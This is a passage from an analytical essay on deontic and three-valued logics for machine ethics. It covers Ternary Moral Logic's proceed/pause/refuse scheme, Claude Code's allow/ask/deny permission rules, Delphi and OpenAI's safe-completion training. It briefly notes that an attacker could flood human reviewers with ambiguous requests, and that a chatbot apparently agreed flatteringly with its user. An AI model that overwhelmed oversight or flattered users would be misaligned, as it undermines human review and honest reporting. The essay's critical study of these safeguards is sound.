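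Suppose the oncoming lane is full of traffic, so the car has to injure either the child or the passenger. Glavaničová and Pascucci mention this kind of case as an example of a conflict within a single source of norms. If that is right, their remedy of ranking the sources doesn't help, and the car still needs a rule for choosing between passengers and pedestrians.

### When every option gets the same verdict

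The tables don't determine what the car should do in a tie, and the car can't avoid the choice by doing nothing. If the car performs only permitted actions and every option is forbidden, its software may return no action. The car then keeps moving at its current speed and hits the child, which is probably worse than braking.

Prolog tries facts and rules in the order in which they appear. If every option is obligatory or permitted, a program that searches for any permitted option and stops at the first answer will therefore choose whichever one the programmer happened to list first. In the solid-line example, the car could hit the child even though a safe lane is available. A designer needs a separate rule for ties, which should at least take the severity of the harm into account.

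### Criticism and later work

The main published criticism comes from Glavaničová and Pascucci, who object to treating conflicts as neutral. They also point out that Kulicki and Trypuz's 2019 notation doesn't indicate the source of each norm. Kulicki and Trypuz chose this notation because it is simple and resembles the usual language of deontic action logic.

In the solid-line example, all three options end up with the value c, but crossing the line breaks only a traffic rule, while the other two injure someone. An engineer who sees only the final values can't tell these cases apart. A program that also recorded which duty each option broke would make the difference clear, and it could help investigators after a crash.

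In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright similarly argues, based on Kant's philosophy of law, that a logic for machines should expose conflicts between legal duties instead of working around them. People can then explicitly qualify the laws until they are consistent. For instance, legislators could add an exception that lets drivers cross a solid line when they need to avoid a collision. This seems better than leaving the car to weigh the rule against a child's safety, although it works only for conflicts that somebody has foreseen.

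Glavaničová and Pascucci's later article *Correctness and Completeness of Programming* distinguishes between the norms people expect a machine to follow, the norms it learns and the actions it performs. A mismatch between them can contribute to an accident. Writing the norms in Prolog would make it easier to compare them with what people expect, but the car could still fail to carry out the program's verdict.

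Musielewicz, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, came to prefer a different ethical theory, a target-centred virtue ethics. On this kind of theory, an action is right if it achieves the aim of the relevant virtue. The aim of benevolence, for example, is the good of others. Musielewicz adopts the theory in *On the Application of Norms within Driverless Cars* (2019), a doctoral thesis that Kulicki supervised, and finds shortcomings in other proposed methods.

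The Deontic Machine has attracted little attention so far, with only two citations listed on the journal's page for the paper. Kulicki and Trypuz have since written *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (2023) with Robert Craven and Marek Sergot, which relates norms for actions to norms for states of affairs. It models a system as a set of states with transitions between them, and uses norms to mark both as acceptable or not. The abstract doesn't mention cars, but the distinction between actions and states would be useful for them. A car might make a legal turn and end up blocking an ambulance, and a table that gives a value only to the turn wouldn't capture the problem.

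## Systems that proceed, pause or refuse

The Deontic Machine gives each of a car's options a value but doesn't specify what the car should do when the values tie. Ternary Moral Logic (TML), which the software developer Lev Goukassian has promoted since 2025, instead gives the machine one of three instructions for each proposed action: +1 (proceed), 0 (pause) or −1 (refuse).

In *Sacred Pause*, Goukassian traces the idea to an experience in January 2024. While in a hospital bed waiting for cancer surgery, Goukassian asked first an AI system and then a doctor, "Can you save my life?" The AI answered immediately, but the doctor paused before promising to try. TML is meant to let machines hesitate in a similar way, and the project calls the 0 state the "Sacred Pause" or "Sacred Zero".

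Goukassian has published two articles in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The project describes the first, *Auditable AI* (2025), as the paper that defines TML. The second, *A ternary logic framework for institutional governance* (2026), is about economic systems. *Ternary Moral Logic Integration with Advanced AI Systems* presents TML as a way to create verifiable "ethical histories" for AI models. Most of the working details are on the project's website and in Goukassian's posts for developers. These also make many technical, legal and financial claims, which the journal did not endorse by accepting the articles.

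### What triggers a pause

The project describes several triggers that detect different things. Sample code in Goukassian's *The Code That Could Save Lives* computes a "moral complexity" score from how many people an action affects, whether it can be undone, how much harm it could do, how fairly it distributes benefits, its long-term effects and its cultural sensitivity. The program pauses if the score is above 0.7. Otherwise it refuses actions that violate core principles and proceeds with the rest.

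A simple case can still be uncertain, however. In the visitor example, the robot doesn't know whether the visitor consents to being recorded. The recording affects one person and the robot can delete it, so the complexity score may well be low. The robot also has no proof of a violation, so it proceeds, although this is a clear case for asking first.

The order of the checks causes a worse problem. If someone tells the robot to announce a patient's diagnosis to an entire ward, the score may exceed 0.7 because the announcement affects many people, can't be undone and could do serious harm. The program then pauses without checking whether the announcement violates a principle. If the instruction were to tell only one visitor, the score might stay below 0.7, and the program would refuse. The larger breach of confidence could therefore get the milder response. Checking for violations first would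 fix this and fit the project's motto, which includes "Refuse when harm is clear."

The project's home page, *Ternary Moral Logic*, describes a system that uses confidence instead of complexity and pauses when its confidence falls between a threshold for refusing and a threshold for permitting. The system also compares the meaning of a planned output with stored descriptions of human rights violations, such as torture and discrimination, and pauses or refuses if they are too similar. Confidence is a closer measure of uncertainty than complexity, but the result depends on how well the confidence score tracks the system's actual errors, because a system that is confidently wrong would not pause.

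A third kind of trigger is a written rule. An overview page, also titled *Ternary Moral Logic*, draws such rules from laws and treaties and gives an example log entry in which a self-driving car proposed to cross a solid white line to overtake. This violated a traffic rule and triggered the Sacred Zero. But nothing in the entry is uncertain, since the rule forbids crossing the line. The action is therefore f in the notation of the earlier logics, and one would expect −1.

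### What happens during a pause

The project's documents also disagree about what the machine does once it reaches 0:

- In HackerNoon's *What the Hell Is SPRL 2.0 and Why Should Hackers Care*, the system tracks a risk score and marks the moment when it crosses a line. The action continues while the system keeps a log.
- On the overview page, the system immediately carries out a preset safe action instead of the proposed one, and notifies people.
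- In *A New Paradigm for AI Safety*, 0 means "indeterminate", and the AI abstains and asks for clarification.
- In *Triadic Logical Structures as Coordination Mechanisms in AI Architectures*, hardware holds the action for 500 milliseconds while the system runs checks.
- In *Ternary Moral Logic & the EU AI Act*, Sacred Zero isn't a pause at all, but a set of rules that nobody can override.

The home page contains two of these accounts. In one passage the pause works by "never halting execution", but in another it halts execution until a person authorizes the system to resume.

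When it is unclear whether a visitor has consented, the HackerNoon version records the visitor and logs the uncertainty, whereas the version that abstains doesn't record until someone answers. A robot that combined the HackerNoon version with the sample code might announce the diagnosis to the whole ward, because the code returns 0, which doesn't stop the action. The two documents may describe different stages of the project, but a designer who followed both would get this result.

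A safe fallback avoids that problem if a safe option exists. In the sample log, the car stays in its lane and slows down, which is sensible if the only reason to change lanes was to overtake. But in the earlier example of the child in the road, staying in the lane would injure the child. A fallback that depends only on the rule in question can't distinguish these situations.

The 500-millisecond pause is easier to justify for payments than for cars. *Triadic Logical Structures* estimates that a bank's system could check identity, balance, fraud and legal compliance and sign the transaction in about 190 milliseconds. It applies the same pause to a car travelling at 30 miles per hour and says that the 22 feet the car covers in that time is enough for emergency braking. This seems to be a mistake, because even a car braking at 1 g, about the limit for ordinary tyres, needs about 30 feet to stop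 from that speed, and over 50 feet if it waits for the pause to end before braking.

#### Who gets consulted

The sample code shows the user a message that the system is considering ethical implications, the factors that made the decision complex, and the words "Seeking human oversight". But it requests oversight only if the case's severity is above 0.8. Otherwise, the function ends without returning a verdict, so the case stays paused with nobody assigned to resolve it.

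*Triadic Logical Structures* is clearer on this point. If the checks succeed, 0 becomes +1, and if they fail, it becomes −1. If they are inconclusive, the system passes the case to human operators and rejects the action by default, which at least ensures that every pause ends. The self-driving car in the sample log, by contrast, notifies a "quorum" of people only after it has acted, so they can only review its decision.

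An attacker could also overwhelm the reviewers by sending many ambiguous requests. The home page proposes a limit of ten pauses per user per minute, but doesn't specify which verdict the eleventh doubtful request gets. When more than 15% of all requests lead to a pause, the system raises its confidence thresholds. If these include the threshold for proceeding, fewer requests would meet it and the number of pauses would increase.

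### The log

TML requires a record of every decision, including decisions to proceed. According to the home page, each entry contains the time, the verdict, the trigger, a confidence score, the alternative actions, risk scores and a digital signature.

Before it acts, the system stores this entry and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the entry. It then derives a key from the hash, and the machine can't act without that key. Under the project's "No Log = No Action" rule, the system halts if logging fails, because there is no key.

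The rule has no emergency exception, so the care robot can't call an ambulance if its storage fails. *Triadic Logical Structures* acknowledges that logging failures become system failures under this design. The home page also assigns 0 to this kind of halt, so an engineer who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the cause was moral doubt or a broken disk.

To prevent an operator from rewriting the logs later, the system combines the hashes of 100,000 decisions into a single hash and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. The home page estimates that each batch costs $2 to $10, and that a system making 10 billion decisions a day would spend about $200,000 a year on this. These figures are inconsistent, because 10 billion decisions make 100,000 batches, which would cost at least $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year.

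The published hash would show whether anyone had altered the log, but not whether the confidence score was accurate or the decision was right. The legal benefits are also doubtful. The home page claims that an unlogged action creates an "irrebuttable presumption of maximum fault" under a US statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519. That statute makes it a crime to destroy or falsify records in order to obstruct an investigation, and it contains no such presumption.

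Six custodians are supposed to share the keys to personal data in the logs, and any four could decrypt it together. The home page lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Amnesty International, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the Partnership on AI, along with a fund administrator and a community representative. The list alone doesn't show that these organizations have agreed to take part. The custodians would protect the evidence and, according to the overview page, approve changes to the rules, but they would not be on call to answer the robot's questions.

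### Is TML a logic?

Despite its name, TML is a decision procedure with three outputs, and it lacks most of what the earlier systems have. *Triadic Logical Structures* compares it with the three-valued logics of Łukasiewicz and Kleene, and argues that TML's third state controls what a system does, while theirs describes sentences. The paper defines transitions from 0 to +1, −1 or a human operator, but it gives no tables for "not", "and" or "or" and does not specify which verdicts follow from others.

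The missing tables would matter for any robot plan with more than one step. Suppose one step is doubtful (0) and another is clearly forbidden (−1). Under the strong Kleene table for "and", the plan takes the lowest value of any step, so the robot refuses. Under the weak Kleene table, any doubtful step makes the whole plan doubtful, so the robot pauses and might ask a person to approve a plan that includes a forbidden step. The motto about refusing when harm is clear supports the strong table. The sample code behaves more like the weak one, since a high complexity score prevents it from detecting a violation.

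TML also has no value for duties. Reporting a missed dose of insulin and playing a song would both get +1, although the robot must do the first and may skip the second. Because TML evaluates only the actions a system proposes, a robot that never proposed to report the dose would never get a refusal, and its log would show no problem. Kalinowski's much older table avoids this by giving a value to not doing something as well as to doing it.

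For the same reason, TML can treat a pause as safe when it isn't. Suppose the patient asks the robot to keep the missed dose private, and the robot pauses because its rules conflict. While it waits, the nurse doesn't know about the dose, so in practice the robot is complying with the patient's request, just as it would be if it refused to report. A designer would need to compare the consequences of waiting with those of each option, and the three verdicts don't provide a way to do this.

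### Evidence that it works

In *The Code That Could Save Lives*, Goukassian reports a test on 1,000 moral scenarios, with 50 ethics researchers validating the results.

| Measure | Two-way system | TML |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 28% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 90% |
| Human trust (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Audit compliance | 61% | 94% |

The article doesn't explain how the scenarios were scored or give the most important number, which is how often TML paused. A system that paused every time would make no harmful decisions, but it would also be useless.

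For the two-way system, harmful and accurate decisions add up to 100%, which suggests that every decision counted as one or the other. For TML they add up to 99%, so either TML hardly ever paused or most of its pauses counted as accurate or harmful decisions. If they counted as accurate, TML could have gained much of its advantage by not answering the difficult questions. A fair comparison would let the two-way system skip the same number of cases.

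Goukassian also reports a Python implementation with more than 5,000 lines of code and 53 passing tests. Such tests can show that a program runs as its author intended, but not that it makes good moral judgments. *Sacred Pause* still asks developers to contribute a score for ethical uncertainty and an engine for asking clarifying questions. These are probably the hardest parts to build, since the first determines when the system pauses and the second helps it end the pause.

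The project also treats the opinions of chatbots as support. When Goukassian explained TML to Kimi, a Chinese AI assistant, Kimi replied that it already ran a version of TML. This is very weak evidence, because chatbots often agree with their users and can describe inaccurately how they work.

TML appears to have had no independent trial or detailed outside assessment. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected a post about it, *Beyond Binary Safety*, under a rule against text that relies on language models, so the rejection isn't a judgment on the idea. *Triadic Logical Structures* acknowledges that the empirical evidence is limited and that the claims rest mainly on reasoning about the design and on prototypes.

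### Allow, ask and deny

Three better-known systems also sort actions or answers into three classes. They are not deontic logics, because they have no rules for deriving one obligation or permission from another. They are useful for comparison because the middle class in each has a fairly definite function.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes it request confirmation, and a deny rule blocks it. A rule can cover a whole tool or only commands that match a pattern. The agent checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

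Suppose a programmer allows an agent to run every command of Git, a program for tracking changes to code. They also add an ask rule for publishing changes and a deny rule for forced publication, which could overwrite a colleague's work. An ordinary publication matches the allow and ask rules, so the agent asks. A forced one matches all three rules, so the agent can't run it.

This gives Claude Code a rule for combining verdicts, which TML lacks. The strictest verdict applies, whatever order the programmer wrote the rules in. This rule resembles Fisher's pessimistic treatment of prohibitions, except that there are no duties for a prohibition to defeat. The agent also checks the parts of a combined command separately, so permission to run a test doesn't extend to a deletion attached to it. But as with the two medicines, two commands that are harmful only in combination can both pass.

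The drawback is that an allow rule can't create an exception to a deny rule, whereas in law express permissions often do. A programmer who denies access to a folder can't then allow access to one file in it, and has to narrow the deny rule instead.

"Ask" means that the programmer wants to make the decision, not that the command has an uncertain moral status. By default, the agent also asks before running most commands that no rule covers. The same question can therefore come from a deliberate rule or from a gap in the rules.

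### Good, discretionary and bad

Delphi is a language model that predicts people's moral judgments. Jiang and colleagues describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), a journal article that followed a first version from 2021. They trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from people in the United States. Given a short description of an action, Delphi labels the action good, discretionary or bad, and can add a phrase such as "it's rude".

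The labels use the same numbers as TML's verdicts, 1, 0 and −1, but here 0 marks a discretionary action, which people regard as acceptable to do or not to do, like choosing a song. A discretionary action is therefore close to "optional" in SDL, and a robot has no reason to pause over it.

Delphi can be uncertain about an action without rating it "discretionary". It could assign about equal probability to "good" and "bad" and very little to "discretionary", for instance when people disagree sharply about the action. The probability-weighted average of the labels' numerical values would then be roughly 0, and a program that reported this average as "discretionary" would present a serious moral dispute as a matter of taste. A designer who wants the robot to ask for help in such cases should use the probabilities rather than the label.

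Delphi has no table for combining labels either. It judges each description as a whole, which lets it respond to details that a table would miss. In one of the researchers' examples, killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, and killing a bear to please your child is wrong. No table could produce these verdicts from separate values for killing a bear and pleasing a child, because pleasing a child is normally good or at least harmless. However, nothing guarantees that Delphi's judgments are consistent. It could label an action bad and also label refraining from it bad, even when no real conflict exists.

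In the 2021 version of the study, human judges accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, an earlier language model not specifically trained for the task. These percentages measure agreement with the judges, not whether the answers were morally correct. According to the 2025 article, Delphi has limited awareness of other cultures and reproduces common social biases.

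### Safe completions

Before its 2025 work on safe completions, OpenAI trained models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it, depending mainly on whether the user's intention seemed harmful. This works badly for questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. Someone who asks how to ignite a large firework may be planning a display or building a bomb, and may word the question the same way in either case.

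*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The method judges the model's answer instead of classifying the request. The model can answer fully, give partial or general help that stays within the safety policy, or refuse and suggest a safer alternative.

During training, the model's reward is based on its answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, which can favour partial help. Suppose detailed ignition instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. General advice about licences and professional equipment scores 0.5 and 1, for the highest reward, 0.5. For a harmless question, a full answer is also safe, so the formula favours answering in full.

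In OpenAI's own tests, models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to comply or refuse. They were also safer, especially on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and their remaining mistakes were less severe. The tests included controlled experiments and comparisons between released models.

The middle response here is to give general advice, rather than to pause or return a verdict of "undecided". The model can do this while completely uncertain about what the user intends, because the advice is acceptable in either case. Similarly, a care robot that doesn't know whether a visitor has heard about the patient's illness could send the silent reminder from the earlier example, which is acceptable either way. This approach requires a third action that is safe under every possibility. There may not be one for the missed insulin dose, since any message that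 alerts the nurse also breaks the patient's confidence.

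## What two-valued deontic logic can do instead

Kalinowski's three values carry no more information than yes-or-no answers to whether an action is obligatory and whether it is forbidden. Glavaničová and Pascucci use this coding in their completeness proof, replacing each deontic value with a pair of ordinary true-or-false sentences.

| Value | Obligatory? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| o | yes | no |
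| f | no | yes |
| n | no | no |
| c | yes | yes |

A logic has three values if it rules out "yes" to both questions, as logics with axiom D do, and four if it allows it. Kulicki and Trypuz's four-valued system needs slightly different questions, "does any code require it?" and "does any code forbid it?", because they don't call an action obligatory when codes conflict over it. In every case, the two answers swap when the questions are about omitting an action instead of doing it.

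The rules for merging codes then become ordinary propositional logic. Let O₁ and F₁ be one code's answers about an action, and O₂ and F₂ another code's answers. The merged answers O and F are:

- Four-valued rule: O is (O₁ or O₂), and F is (F₁ or F₂).
- Pessimistic rule: F is (F₁ or F₂), and O is (O₁ or O₂) and not F.
- Optimistic rule: O is (O₁ or O₂), and F is (F₁ or F₂) and not O.

Suppose the nursing code requires the robot to report a missed dose and a privacy agreement forbids it. The four-valued rule gives "yes" for both O (obligatory) and F (forbidden). Under the pessimistic rule, the "yes" for F changes O to "no", so reporting is forbidden.

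Written this way, the pessimistic and optimistic rules both pool the demands and then delete one answer if there is a conflict. A program can pool all the codes first and delete at the end. This gives the same verdict as merging the codes one by one, but the program keeps a record of the conflict, and the designer can switch rules without merging the codes again.

### Actions as sets of outcomes

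The coding doesn't explain why an action gets "no" to both questions. A two-valued logic that the Swedish philosopher Krister Segerberg published in 1982 does better here. In the version that Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Deontic Action Logics*, present, an action is a set of possible outcomes. Some outcomes are legal, some are illegal, none are both, and some may be neither. Then:

- α is permitted, P(α), if all its outcomes are legal.
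- α is forbidden, F(α), if all its outcomes are illegal.

P is therefore strong permission, as logicians of action use the term. The action α ⊓ β has the outcomes that α and β share, α ⊔ β has every outcome of either action, and ᾱ has all the outcomes that α lacks.

In an example from Areces and colleagues, drinking while driving is forbidden, so every outcome that belongs to both actions is illegal. If drinking in a parked car is legal, then drinking has both legal and illegal outcomes, so it is neither permitted nor forbidden.

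An action can also be neither permitted nor forbidden because the norms don't classify its outcomes. Giving the patient a painkiller is mixed, since it covers both the prescribed dose and an overdose. Under the care robot's original code, recording a visitor is unclassified. We can tell these cases apart by describing the action more narrowly. "Giving the prescribed dose" is permitted and "giving an overdose" is forbidden, but no narrower description of recording is permitted or forbidden until somebody writes a rule. In Kalinowski's table, giving the painkiller and recording the visitor would both have the value n.

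Segerberg's logic has three deontic axioms, in addition to propositional logic and the usual laws for combining sets:

- P(α ⊔ β) ↔ P(α) ∧ P(β)
- F(α ⊔ β) ↔ F(α) ∧ F(β)
- P(α) ∧ F(α) ↔ α = 0

Here 0 is the impossible action. It has no outcomes, so it is trivially true that all its outcomes are legal and that all are illegal. Segerberg proved the logic sound and complete, and Areces and colleagues prove this again algebraically.

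As Kulicki and Trypuz note, a permitted action stays permitted in combination with any other. This works better than Fisher's table for the two medicines that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose giving both is forbidden. If giving the first medicine were permitted, giving it along with the second would be permitted too. Giving both would then be permitted and forbidden, which only an impossible action can be, and giving both is possible. The designer therefore can't enter "giving the first medicine" as permitted, and has to enter "giving the first medicine without the second" instead.

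#### Adding obligation

Segerberg's logic has no separate operator for obligation. Trypuz and Kulicki add one in their 2011 paper, along with a record of which actions are possible in each situation. Their example is a crossroads where a sign requires drivers to turn left or right. Either turn is then permitted. Driving straight on is forbidden, because a driver can't do it while turning. If an accident closes the road to the left, turning right becomes obligatory.

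This approach can represent a duty to report a missed dose by phone or by message, which Fisher's calculus couldn't. The duty can hold although neither option is obligatory by itself, and if the phone line fails, sending a message becomes obligatory. The approach also avoids Ross's paradox. A duty to post a letter doesn't entail a duty to post it or burn it, because that second duty would imply that burning the letter is permitted.

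The drawback is that every outcome of an obligatory action must be legal. If the robot can remind the patient in a way that reveals the illness to a visitor, and revealing it is forbidden, then "reminding the patient" can't be obligatory. The designer has to require "reminding the patient without revealing the illness" instead. This takes more care, but it removes a conflict that the tables would otherwise have to resolve later. One axiom also excludes situations in which everything the agent can do is forbidden, which Trypuz and Kulicki call "deontic hell". They leave the prevention of such situations to the people who write the norms.

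#### Closing the gaps

A designer may also want to rule out unclassified outcomes. Areces and colleagues describe five versions of Segerberg's logic that do this to different degrees. One requires every basic action to be permitted or forbidden. This is too crude because if drinking while driving is possible and forbidden, neither drinking nor driving is permitted, so both would have to be forbidden. Another version classifies only the most specific combinations, such as drinking and not driving, so a basic action can be part of both permitted and forbidden combinations.

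That version needs a finite list of basic actions. Castro and Maibaum (2014), in *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies*, point out that Segerberg's own logic can't express the closure principle, because it has no most specific actions. Even ten basic actions, each done or not done, give up to 1,024 combinations to classify. The matrix systems need just ten values, but only because they assume that the value of a combination depends entirely on the values of its parts.

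### Kalinowski's logic as a special case

Kulicki and Trypuz rebuild Kalinowski's logic inside Segerberg's. They treat legal outcomes as good and illegal ones as bad, and add three axioms:

- P(δ) ∨ F(δ), for every most specific action δ
- ¬F(1) ∧ ¬P(1), where 1 is the action that covers all outcomes
- P(α) ↔ F(ᾱ)

In words, every fully specified act is good or bad, not everything is good, not everything is bad, and the complement of a good action is bad. P now corresponds to Kalinowski's obligation. A neutral action is one with both good and bad outcomes, which is what Kalinowski meant by the word, and an action is weakly permitted if it is good or neutral. K1's single axiom can then be proved. A two-valued logic can therefore reproduce the three-valued table and explain where the middle value comes from.

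Taken literally, though, the new axioms contradict Segerberg's. The impossible action 0 is permitted, and its complement is 1. The last axiom therefore implies that 1 is forbidden, which the axiom before it rules out. The obvious repair is to apply the last axiom only to actions other than 0 and 1. Kulicki and Trypuz evidently mean to treat the impossible action as a special case, since they count it as neutral.

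The repaired axioms are consistent but very restrictive. If a fully specified act is good, its complement must be bad, so every other outcome is bad. By the same argument, if such an act is bad, every other outcome is good. There can therefore be exactly one good outcome and one bad one, as in the model that Kulicki and Trypuz draw. If reporting a missed dose and locking the door are both obligatory, the axioms make them the same action. The model also cannot represent Antigone's dilemma, because a good action and a bad one have no outcome in common, so doing both at once is impossible.

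The embedding is useful for understanding Kalinowski, but I doubt anyone should program a robot with it. A designer could leave out the last axiom. An action can then be wholly good without its omission being wholly bad, so the robot is permitted to play a harmless song but doesn't have to.

### Are the tables clearer and faster?

Kulicki and Trypuz claim that the main advantages of many-valued deontic logic are that it is intuitively clear and has good computational properties. In their 2016 chapter on conflicting norms, they specifically cite its "efficient decidability", which they consider especially important for artificial systems.

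The tables are easy to read, and a nurse could check one without knowing any logic, but it is less clear what the entries mean. A robot's n might stand for a mixed type, a harmless option, a gap in the code or, in the four-valued system, a conflict. Segerberg's definitions take longer to learn, but they require the designer to state most of these differences explicitly.

Few methods are faster than Fisher's tables for working out the value of a long description. But a designer also needs to check whether a set of norms is consistent, or whether one norm follows from others. The simplest way is to go through every assignment of the three values to the basic actions, which takes 3ⁿ rows for *n* actions. Ten actions give 59,049 rows and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A computer that checks a million rows a second would need about an hour for twenty actions and more than six years for thirty.

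Better methods, such as Ciuciura's for K1, can skip most of these rows, but they can't always avoid the difficulty. We can turn any formula of ordinary propositional logic into a K1 formula by replacing each of its letters with a sentence of the form "action *a* is obligatory". Checking consistency is therefore at least as hard in K1 as in propositional logic, where it is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case.

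SDL looks worse at first because the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder. Stenseke reports this result for the modal logics K and T, and it also holds for SDL, which lies between them in strength.

SDL's extra difficulty comes from nested operators, as in "it is obligatory that recording be forbidden". K1 has no such sentences, because its operators apply to actions and not to other norms. A fair comparison would remove them from SDL too. To show that a set of norms with *m* obligation operators and no nesting is consistent, we need the actual world and, for each false obligation, one acceptable world where the action isn't done. If all the obligations are true, one acceptable world besides the actual one is enough. So *m* + 1 worlds always suffice, and a program can check a model that small quickly. Checking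 consistency is then NP-complete, as it is for K1.

| Task | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Computing one action's value from Fisher's tables | one pass through the description |
| Checking consistency in K1 or Fisher's calculus | NP-complete |
| Checking consistency in SDL without nested operators | NP-complete |
| Checking consistency in SDL with nested operators | PSPACE-complete |

A robot's ethical code can often do without nested deontic operators, though they may matter to a legislature that makes rules about rules. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) describe two hospital robots, one of which can end a patient's life support while the other can delay pain medication. They write four possible ethical codes for the robots in SDL, without nested operators, and translate them into the input language of the theorem prover Hyper. They use the prover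 to show that only one of the codes guarantees the best outcome, which requires that neither robot takes its harmful action. The outcome is guaranteed in every acceptable world, so the result assumes that both robots obey the code.

Some richer two-valued logics do need more computation. Castro and Maibaum's logic, which can also describe what is true after an action, stays within PSPACE. They note that most comparable logics are EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the worst cases need exponential time. Stenseke cites a deontic logic by Governatori and colleagues that computes both weak and strong permissions in polynomial time. It does this by allowing only very simple statements, with no "and" or "or" inside an obligation. Speed seems to depend much more on what a logic can express than on how many truth values it has.

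### Conditional duties and duties after a violation

The matrix systems can't express many of the rules a robot's code would contain, because their sentences describe only the status of actions. They can't express "if the patient misses a dose, the robot must report it", for example, because nothing in the language stands for the fact that the patient missed a dose. This is easy to fix by adding sentences about facts. Areces and colleagues do this for Segerberg's logic, so that a rule can make permission to drive depend on having a licence. The same addition would work for K1 or Fisher's calculus.

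Duties that arise after a violation are harder to express, even in SDL. The standard example is Chisholm's paradox. Furbach and colleagues use a version about theft. A person must not steal, but does. If the person steals, they must be punished, and if they don't steal, they must not be punished. These statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Write *s* for "the person steals" and *p* for "the person is punished". Here are three ways to express the statements in SDL.

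| Statement | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person must not steal | O¬*s* | O¬*s* | O¬*s* |
| The person steals | *s* | *s* | *s* |
| If they steal, they must be punished | *s* → O*p* | O(*s* → *p*) | *s* → O*p* |
| If they don't steal, they must not be punished | O(¬*s* → ¬*p*) | O(¬*s* → ¬*p*) | ¬*s* → O¬*p* |

Version A is inconsistent. The theft makes punishment obligatory, but by axiom K, the duty not to steal and the last line together make it forbidden. Version B is consistent, but its rule about punishing thieves follows from the duty not to steal and so adds nothing. "If they steal, they must receive a medal" would follow just as well. In version C, the last line follows from the fact that the person stole. Hyper can detect these faults automatically, which would be useful for a code with hundreds of rules.

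Furbach and colleagues prefer version C because it keeps the conditions outside the duties. But it has the odd consequence that an innocent person is punished in every acceptable world, because the person must not steal and must be punished.

Adding facts to Fisher's calculus wouldn't avoid this. Suppose the robot must not reveal a patient's illness, and must apologize if it does. Once it has revealed the illness, keeping the secret and apologizing both have the value o. Since o ⊓ o = o, the robot must both keep the secret and apologize for revealing it.

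The order of events is missing. Castro and Maibaum write [α]φ for "φ is true after any execution of α". A designer can then state that revealing the illness is forbidden, and that after the robot reveals it, apologizing is obligatory. The duties hold at different times, so they don't combine into an absurd duty. Castro and Maibaum developed their logic for much the same problem, describing faults in computer systems and how the systems recover from them.

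Ju and van Eijck make a similar distinction in *To Do Something Else* (2016). In their logic, if killing is forbidden, so is killing followed by surrendering. But surrendering may be permitted once the killing has happened, so someone who has broken one rule can still do the right thing next. A table that assigns a single value to "killing and surrendering" can't distinguish the whole sequence from its second step.

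### Rules with exceptions

SDL's other well-known weakness is that conflicting duties make it derive everything. Defeasible logic avoids this by letting one rule defeat another. Roughly, a rule's conclusion holds if the rule applies and every opposing rule is either inapplicable or weaker. Suppose the robot has three rules:

- If the patient misses a dose, report it.
- If the patient asks for privacy, don't report it.
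- If the missed dose is insulin, report it. This rule is stronger than the privacy rule.

If the patient misses insulin and asks for privacy, the robot must report the dose. If the patient misses a vitamin tablet and asks for privacy, the opposing rules are equally strong, so neither conclusion can be derived. The robot again has no verdict, although the logic has no third value and every sentence is either derivable or not. Designers can combine this approach with the logics of action. For example, *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019) builds default reasoning on Segerberg's logic.

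### Wright's case for exposing conflicts

Wright thinks drawing neither conclusion is the wrong response to a conflict between laws. In one of Wright's examples, the law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases, and then a local agency puts a stop sign in front of a base. Kant's claim that duties can't conflict is therefore false as a description of actual law, so Wright reads it as a demand on lawmakers. When laws conflict, an authority has to change or rank them until they are consistent, because enforcing the law is wrong while people's duties are unsettled.

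By this standard, SDL fails because it rules out conflicts between laws, and logics that tolerate contradictions fail because they let people leave them unresolved. Wright also repeats a technical objection to logics with extra truth values. If Smith must fight in a war or perform alternative service, and must not fight, it should follow that Smith must perform the service, but many of these logics can't derive that conclusion.

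The technical objection doesn't apply to Fisher's calculus, where actions have three values but sentences have two. If fighting is forbidden, the choice between fighting and service can be obligatory only if service is. But the demand for a resolution does apply, because the pessimistic and optimistic rules each settle every conflict in the same way, without anyone deciding whether the duty or the prohibition should prevail in that particular case.

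#### Writing the conflict as a program

Wright's proposal uses answer set programming, in which a program can have several solutions. In the main example, one law requires the punishment of anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. A natural first attempt has these rules:

- Punish killers unless they are minors.
- Don't punish minors unless they are killers.

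Each rule's exception applies, so the only solution contains the facts and no decision about punishment. Wright instead makes each rule hold unless the program reaches the opposite conclusion. This gives two solutions, one in which the minor should be punished and one in which the minor should not be.

The final version also records which rule gave way in each solution. This produces a third solution in which both rules give way and nothing is decided, so Wright adds a constraint that every solution must contain a ruling. Two solutions remain, and the program's users must select one. Logicians call this "credulous" reasoning, as opposed to "skeptical" reasoning, which accepts only what all the solutions share.

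In another example, a person shoots an attacker after trying to retreat. The rule against murder forbids the shooting and the rule on self-defence permits it, so the program has two solutions. Criminal law has long settled this question, so the programmer writes self-defence into the murder rule as an exception, which leaves only the solution that permits the shooting. The murder rule also keeps a general clause that allows further exceptions, such as necessity, when new cases arise.

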